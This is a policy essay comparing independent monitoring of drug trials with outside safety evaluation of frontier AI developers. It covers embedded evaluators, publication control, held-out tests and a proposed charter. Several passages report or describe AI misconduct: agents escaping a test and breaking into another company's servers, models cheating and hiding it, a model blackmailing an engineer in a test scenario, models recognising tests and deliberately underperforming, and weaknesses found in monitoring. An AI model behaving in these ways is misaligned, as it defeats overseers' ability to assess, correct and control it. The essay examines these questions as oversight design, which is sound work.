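A regulator can also find a weakness and approve the drug anyway. In the rivaroxaban trial, patients on warfarin had an INR in the target range only 55% of the time on average, less than in comparable trials, and the organizers had not given hospitals specific dosing instructions. POGO, a US watchdog group, quotes an FDA staff review's finding that this "biased the study in favor of rivaroxaban". Two clinical reviewers recommended against approval. According to Citeline's *Xarelto Approval For AF Stroke Risk Reduction Tested FDA’s Comparative Efficacy Powers*, the FDA division's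 leaders would have refused approval only if the drug were clearly inferior to approved ones. Cardiovascular Business' *NEJM* reports that Fleming and his fellow statistician Emerson worried that rivaroxaban could be worse than warfarin "used skillfully", but noted that the trial's patients may have been harder to treat.

**Independent re-analysis.** Outsiders can check a sponsor's calculations, but in ROCKET AF the early checks were not very independent. The trial's executive committee, whose members included employees of both companies, did one of them. Its first published letter left out the laboratory samples, although a peer reviewer had asked about them. After the former FDA pharmacologist Bob Powell complained, a second letter included the samples and gave results consistent with the original report. The FDA and its European counterpart were reviewing a drug they had approved. The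 FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, had co-chaired the executive committee, though he recused himself.

Both regulators concluded that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. The FDA (2016) called the meter's effects on strokes and bleeding "minimal". The regulators were probably right overall, since patients on warfarin did about as well as those in other trials, and fatal bleeding remained less common on rivaroxaban. But the laboratory comparison covered only about 11,000 of the 160,000 INR measurements. POGO's *FDA Says Faulty Devices Had "Minimal" Impact on Trial* quotes the executive committee as conceding that a fully informative analysis would need paired readings throughout the trial, which do not exist.

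### How a committee can make a weak trial look strong

When Cohen questioned Janssen about ROCKET AF, the company cited its sharing of data with the safety monitoring board as evidence that it had acted responsibly. But a board's recommendation to continue a trial means only that its members saw no reason to stop, given the data they received. They may never have considered whether the comparison was fair, and they may not have known where the data came from. Readers could easily mistake the board's involvement for a finding by independent experts that the trial was sound.

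A monitoring committee offers even less reassurance when a company runs several trials. Suppose the company tests a useless tablet in five trials, each with an excellent committee and a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a benefit. The chance that at least one trial finds a benefit is about 12%. If the company publishes only that trial, readers will see a well-monitored trial in which the tablet appeared to work.

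Nobody seems to have tested how much a monitoring committee raises readers' trust in a trial. Researchers could give doctors the same trial summary with and without a sentence about independent monitoring, and ask how likely they are to prescribe the drug. If the sentence makes a biased design more persuasive, a company gains from appointing eminent members even if it does not intend to take their advice on the design.

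Removing the committee would leave the design just as biased and the patients less safe. Members can do more by using their influence before they sign the charter. For example, a respected cardiologist whose name the company wants on its heart trial can refuse to join if patients in the comparison group would get only half the usual dose. Authors could also report which data the committee reviewed and whether it saw any checks on their accuracy. In ROCKET AF, this might have led readers to question how reliable the portable meter was.

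## Who checks frontier AI developers from outside, and on what terms?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, run most safety tests on their own models and choose the outsiders who check their work. In autumn 2026 two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both can remove parts of the evaluators' reports, and no evaluator can stop them from training or releasing a model.

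### How developers test their models

An AI safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. To test what a model can do, evaluators might ask it to break into a practice computer network. To test how it behaves, they might give it a task that is easier to finish by cheating, and see whether it cheats and then hides it. To test safeguards, they might try to get it to explain how to make a weapon.

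Developers' own staff do most of the safety testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside evaluations as a supplement to the company's own. Outsiders tested GPT-5 for skills such as deceiving people, planning laboratory work and attacking computers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law with a similar division of labor. Developers would test their own models, publish a summary and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

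The best-known outside evaluator is METR, an American nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI system can complete by itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that its first tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were informal pilots, and that nobody should think it had audited either model.

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release, which taught them little about how a company trained a model or how the model behaved when the company's own staff used it. Testing at that stage also comes too late to prevent incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

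### The September pledge and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that day that his company would do the same.

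Amodei cited banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic later argued that a large bank, like an AI company, knows its own risks better than any outsider does, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

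Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding", and its single page doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore choose and pay its own evaluator, limit access and edit the report, and still claim to be complying. The terms of the reviews depend on each company's own agreements.

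### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas included having their employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

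Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. According to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

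The companies reasonably worry about trade secrets. METR works with both of them, and in August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. If an evaluator found that one step in a model's training rewarded it for hiding its mistakes, the details of that step would show readers how serious the problem was, but would also help a rival copy the company's methods.

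### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the models' architecture are off limits. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and that it will generally try to share architectural details when a risk depends on them. Other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work.

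Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are much closer to what Amodei promised than the strict control Reuters said Anthropic was still seeking ten days earlier.

Other evaluators get less access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. The third tier, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical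 and biological weapons in a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, is to simulate attacks on Anthropic's models and test whether the models behave as intended.

Anthropic says that new evaluators must first show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. This is sensible, but an evaluator that hopes to move up to the next tier has a reason not to upset the company in its first report.

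In November, METR published the results of several months spent studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, an early test of how much readers will learn from outside checks. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

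Readers could not check all of the reasoning behind that conclusion, because Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that METR relied on most. The redactions covered an analysis of what might slow the trend down, one of the first things a skeptic would want to read. The report was also an easy test of Anthropic's promise not to veto findings, because the company had been saying much the same about its own progress.

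### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, which it described as a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behavior, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
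- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two also expect to agree on a test of the software that monitors OpenAI's models.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests of model behavior that OpenAI runs late in training.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

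The developer chose the evaluator in every arrangement in the table, and none of the evaluators has the power to stop anything.

| Evaluator | What it sees, and when | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, continuously | METR, from donations | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of the August risk report | Not reported | Anthropic must approve |
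| Accenture at Anthropic | Limited access at first | Anthropic | Anthropic can approve reports while the relationship is new |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | Not reported | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of models from one training run | METR, from donations | METR, after redactions |
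| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Not reported | Transluce, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Not reported | Goodfire, after redactions |

OpenAI's critics focused on assessors' access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports comments by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many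 cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could look for proof in the system's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If Apollo found no proof and OpenAI declined to confirm, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not tell readers that the system had been off.

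Apollo defends its terms on the grounds that they protect its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo will publish two reports, list the questions it could not assess and explain how any redactions affect what readers can judge. It calls the work a pilot. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

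Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. He is right, because the assessors need permission to talk to most staff and employees normally don't. OpenAI instead presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which are much easier to meet.

California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over records or change its practices, but none of the four assessors can.

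### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, so a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI matters to their work. In early October the company fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

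KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterward.

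In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said the three researchers had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

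Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence against former staff, and people who had mishandled secrets would have a motive to blame their employer. But the effect on evaluators depends on what the remaining employees believe. An engineer who thinks talking frankly with METR could get her fired will probably say less, even if OpenAI fired her colleagues for something else.

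The three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, treats clear and reasonable rules as an early test of that agreement. Apollo's list of approved employees is at least clear, and it protects the people on it, but it probably discourages other employees.

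### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than most. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, and that it raised $71 million in six months, mainly from donors. The companies do let METR use their models for free in its tests.

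Gyges objects more to METR's personal ties to AI companies than to its financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees have space in the research center where it works. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited. METR's staff also include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic.

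METR's researchers and many of the companies' safety staff fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which should make METR quick to report a dangerous model. But its researchers may still go easy on friends who are responsible for that model. In September, before the six evaluators moved in, Gyges also thought METR had too few staff to act as a check. Six people are still very few for a company of Anthropic's size.

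METR's dependence on access is harder to fix. It has tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. In their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their findings after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted nonpublic information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that some of their decisions reflected a worry that a harsher report might deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

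Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody embedded in a developer should have other significant commercial business with it. Their public conditions also include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the conditions, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

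*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of the evaluation, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract. But its joint business with Anthropic gives it a further reason to avoid embarrassing the company, one that would remain even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

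Goodfire's independence is also doubtful, since its main audience is the company it is assessing. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence, but criticizing a possible future buyer is awkward.

Even an independent evaluator can miss a problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that access to developers produces useful results. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI first offered the researchers two days on site, later extended to six over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much to read that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong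 or missed important details, according to Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt.

More time on a narrower question can work better. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. They did this without employee-like access to the whole company.

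## Could a trial-style firewall work for AI safety evaluations?

A trial-style firewall could work only in part for AI safety evaluations. It could keep an AI developer from seeing the questions in a safety test, but it could seldom keep the developer from learning how its model behaves, because the developer has the model and can test it at any time. Nobody appears to have proposed a data monitoring committee for AI development by that name, so anyone arguing for one has to draw on broader comparisons with drug testing and on proposals for other kinds of oversight.

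### The comparisons people have drawn

The closest comparison is *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials. It lists data and safety monitoring boards, ethics committees and independent auditors as standard for drugs but not for AI. The author estimates that drug developers spend 50% to 90% of their research budgets on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a few percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the drug total includes failed candidates and trials of whether drugs work. The author also concedes a difference that matters more for a committee, which is that drug trials look for harm to the people who take the drug, while the worst fears about AI include people using it to harm others.

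In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, some of whom work for AI companies, argue that AI evaluators should learn from how drug regulators test products in stages and keep collecting reports after release. Such reports revealed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, most often in boys aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues say the lesson is hard to apply to AI because people use one model for almost anything, and it can respond differently to the same input.

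Other proposals would give boards power over training. Under the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), a board could pause a training run if, for example, the model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a single national project whose board could block the training of new models under an act of Congress. Both boards resemble a regulator more than a data monitoring committee.

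### The argument, premise by premise

The case for copying the trial firewall rests on six premises:

1. People with a stake in the result make decisions while the evidence is still coming in.
2. Knowing the results could bias those decisions, or the evidence itself.
3. Somebody else can keep the results from them.
4. They can do their work without the results.
5. Outsiders who see the results can tell when something is wrong.
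6. Somebody acts on the outsiders' advice.

AI developers have a stake in their evaluations, and knowing the results could bias them. A company whose model is close to a danger threshold might stop testing early, or train the model on questions like the ones it failed.

Keeping the results from the developer is much harder. In the heart trial, withholding the treatment codes is enough to keep the company blind, but an AI model has no such codes. If an outside group finds that a model can break into a computer network, the developer can learn the same thing by running a similar test.

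An AI developer also needs to see the results during testing so that it can repair dangerous faults. The tablet stays the same throughout its trial, so the company can wait. AI developers, however, test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it, as a standards specialist explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Outsiders can recognize some dangers, but they cannot easily show that a danger is absent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several. A trial's committee can also miss a rare side effect,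 but it knows how many patients took the drug and for how long.

The last premise, that somebody acts on the advice, depends on who could make a developer listen. The trial firewall does not transfer as it stands, because the developer has the results and needs them. A firewall around an outsider's test questions is more realistic, because the developer does not need to see them.

### Hiding the test instead of the result

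A held-out test is an evaluation whose contents the developer never sees, so it cannot train a model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare the risk of such training with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognized the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs, and changed how the emission controls worked when the car was not being tested. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

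Keeping test questions secret is difficult because evaluators usually send them to a model on the developer's own computers, where the developer could record them all. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could verify it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private set.

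The developer has secrets as well, such as the model's internal structure and training methods. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let P be what each side wants to keep private and R what it needs to learn from the other, with D for the developer and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

P(D) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(D) ≠ ∅

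The evaluator may need training details that the developer keeps confidential. The developer may need proof that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the test.

Bucknall and colleagues consider three solutions. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and confirm to each what it needs to know, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography might one day prove that nobody recorded the questions, though the researchers knew of no work that achieved this. Secure hardware, which runs a test without showing either side the other's data, has worked in a demonstration, but only on a simple benchmark, and the evaluator could see the model's structure.

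Of these, the intermediary is most like an independent statistical group, and it needs no new technology. It would have to run the model on its own secure computers, or on machines that the developer cannot monitor. Otherwise it would have the same problem as the evaluators.

Hiding the questions is not enough if the developer can keep asking for scores. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of situations, and an evaluator tests it in 200 of them. The developer submits twenty slightly different versions, none actually better than the others, and releases the one with the best score. That version will typically appear to cheat in only about 6% of situations. The developer has picked a lucky result, much as a trial team would by testing its data repeatedly. The evaluator could limit the number of submissions, or test the final version on fresh questions.

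Some people object that secrecy keeps evaluators from using the developer's knowledge. Anthropic once said that it could have helped METR test a model more effectively if it had known more about METR's approach. Merck's statisticians made a similar argument for preparing their own interim reports. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the developer can give evaluators more information about the model without learning what they will ask it. The evaluators may waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but that seems acceptable in exchange for a test the developer cannot prepare for.

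Secret tests are also hard for the public to check. A Cato Institute commentary makes this complaint about a White House plan for vetting models, under which the government would not publish its criteria or its partners' names. The solution for trial charters would work here too. Evaluators could publish their method and the names of those involved at the start, and the questions once they have stopped using them.

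### Fixing the rules and reading the raw results

Developers already set thresholds in advance. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies describe abilities that would call for stronger precautions, such as helping somebody develop a biological weapon. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and it usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. A charter signed with outsiders before testing would make it harder for the company to change its thresholds quietly. The charter could also name the people who must receive the results, so that the manager responsible for the launch was not the only one to see a worrying finding.

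An outside group could analyze the raw results even when the developer has already seen them. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 12 of 200 test runs. Eight of those attempts crash the test, and the developer's software discards crashed runs as technical failures. The developer honestly reports 4 cases in 192 runs, or 2%. An outsider with all 200 records would find 6%. The developer would still see everything but would no longer control what everyone else sees. This safeguard works only if the group receives every record. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood at first did not.

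### A trial where a real committee could sit

Some AI safety studies are randomized trials with human participants, so they could have an ordinary data monitoring committee. The largest public example, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory skills that somebody could misuse.

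They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three of the central tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved. They found no sign that AI helped beginners complete all three.

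The result offers only limited reassurance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were only nine successes in all, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Of the people with AI, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. An unplanned analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what current ones could do.

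The trial had many of the safeguards of a good clinical trial. An independent statistician randomized the participants, and only two of the study staff knew who had AI. Three blinded outsiders decided who had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis. But Hong and colleagues mention no data monitoring committee or interim analysis in their account of the trial's design, oversight and statistics, so it apparently had neither. They say the study meets the CONSORT 2025 reporting standard, which does not require authors to report whether they had a committee.

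An ethics board approved the protocol, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and security experts helped with the design and authorized publication. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct. Still, a developers' organization had a seat on the board that decided whether to publish the results, and a data monitoring committee's independence rules are meant to prevent that.

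A monitoring committee would probably have added little to this trial, because everyone started together, the work was fairly safe, and eight weeks left little time for a review. A committee would be more useful in a larger, more informative trial. If about 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. A laboratory would probably have to take them in batches over many months, and results would build up while the developer was deciding whether to release the model.

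A drug trial's committee can protect patients from a deadly drug by advising that the trial stop. Stopping an AI study would protect almost nobody if the model were teaching beginners to make viruses, because the danger comes from people outside the study who can use the model. An AI committee would therefore need to advise the developer about the model's release as well as the researchers about the study.

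### A charter for one model

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June. In January, before the final stage of training, it signs a charter with a committee of five: a virologist, a computer security specialist, two researchers who study model behavior, and a statistician. An outside scientific body chooses the members, who receive a fixed fee and agree to do no other work for the developer until two years after the release. An independent test group runs the held-out tests and a laboratory study of 500 beginners, half of whom can use the model.

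| Who | What they see before the committee gives its advice |
|---|---|
| Developer's training staff | Their own tests, and whether the outside tests ran properly |
| Developer's launch managers | The timetable |
| Independent test group | The model, the held-out questions, every test record and the study results by group |
| Committee | The test group's reports, and any record it asks for |
| Government safety institute | The charter |
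| Public | The charter, without the test questions |

The charter sets two triggers. The first is a z-score of at least 2 in favor of the beginners who have the model, either halfway through the laboratory study or at its end. The second is a single confirmed case of the model breaking out of its test environment, just as one death from liver failure can stop some drug trials.

By April, 250 participants have finished. Of the 125 with the model, 19 have completed the sequence, compared with 8 of the 125 without it. By the formula used earlier for deaths, the z-score is 11 ÷ √27, or about 2.1, which crosses the trigger. The committee asks the test group to verify who had the model and to check whether one unusually able batch of participants produced the gap.

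The members then recommend that the developer delay the release until it has shown that its safeguards stop the model from giving this help. The study used a version without safeguards, as Hong and colleagues' trial did, so the result shows what a user could get from the model if the safeguards failed. The recommendation goes to the developer's board and head of safety, not to the launch team. It states the kind of danger and the approximate size of the effect so that the developer knows what to fix.

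The developer has ten days to choose one of three replies:

- **Accept.** It delays the release and tells the committee what it will change.
- **Propose a fix.** It changes the safeguards, and the test group attacks them with methods the developer has not seen.
- **Reject.** It explains its reasons in writing. The committee sends the advice and the reply to the government institute, and the developer waits another 30 days before releasing the model.

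The developer may not edit the committee's advice, replace its members, or release the same model under another name. If the developer breaks these rules, the committee may publish its recommendation.

A trigger of 2 is deliberately easy to cross. With two looks, a model that gives no help would set it off about 4% of the time, and each false alarm would delay the developer by some weeks. The trigger would miss a real doubling of the success rate about three times in ten. If the danger is a homemade virus, the developer should probably accept more false alarms than this to miss fewer real increases.

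### Objections

Many AI tests have no control group, which leaves a committee with nothing to compare. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute said in July 2025 that many tests of whether models secretly work against their users relied on anecdotes and lacked "hypotheses and control conditions". For instance, researchers had set up a scene in which a model could blackmail an engineer, and kept closing off its other options until it did. Such a demonstration shows that the behavior is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. A committee could help improve the tests by insisting, before testing starts, on comparisons such as the same scene without the threat to the model, or the previous model in the same scene.

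A more serious problem is that models, unlike drugs, can detect that they are being tested and may change their behavior. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well during an evaluation and differently after release. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Hiding the questions from the developer does not solve this, since the model has to read them. The committee could ask for records of real use inside the company and for access to the model's internal workings, but neither would prove that a well-behaved model is safe. It should therefore treat a bad result as strong evidence of danger and a good one as weak evidence of safety.

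Developers also keep changing their models. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. That was realistic, but the trial did not test one fixed treatment. The charter would have to specify which changes require new tests. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators check, without revealing how the model works, that the released version is the one they tested. But a developer that updates a model every few weeks would not wait months for a laboratory study each time. The committee would have to reserve such studies for major versions and use quicker tests in between.

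There are also very few frontier developers, so the same experts would keep dealing with the same companies. A heart specialist who is dropped by one drug company can work with dozens of others, but an AI evaluator who offends two or three developers may have no one left to evaluate. Fixed terms and an outside body that assigns members would reduce the pressure to please developers, but would not remove the friendships and shared beliefs that Gyges describes between evaluators and developers.

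Finally, the developer could ignore the advice, as a drug company can. At most AI companies, the committee would not have a strong board to appeal to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve developers and finds that a board-level risk committee provides oversight at only three. At most of the others, the chief executive has wide discretion over whether to go ahead. OpenAI scores well because its board can reverse management's decisions. But senior managers brief the board's safety committee on major releases, according to The Decoder. An outside monitoring committee would at least give those directors a source of information that management did not control.

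### Does a firewall need a regulator behind it?

Trial firewalls began within trials, not with regulators. The Coronary Drug Project adopted its firewall on the advice of its own Policy Board, and the public body funding the trial accepted it. A funder that wants a reliable answer can therefore impose a firewall on the people it pays. In AI, the developer usually pays for the model, the tests or both, leaving no outside funder to do the same.

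The regulator seems to matter a great deal in company trials. A company that lets its interim results spread risks having to run another trial, as LIGHT's sponsor found. In early cancer trials, where the FDA has approved drugs without a firewall, companies have seldom kept themselves blind to the results. Many of those trials have no control group results to hide, but the contrast still suggests that companies accept the inconvenience of a firewall mainly when they would lose something without one.

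AI developers would lose much less. No US regulator has to approve a model before its release, so nobody can reject one because its developer saw the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have little bargaining power, since a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to work with them. Testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation depends on agreements with five developers, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that it is not independent of the industry. The European Union has somewhat more power, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

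Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal requirement might force developers to give evaluators so much access that it endangered the model's security. A regulator could avoid most of that risk with a narrower rule, refusing to count any safety result if the developer had seen the questions beforehand or had chosen the best of many attempts. Developers would then have their own reason to keep the firewall intact, as drug companies do, but only if they could not release the model until the regulator accepted the result.
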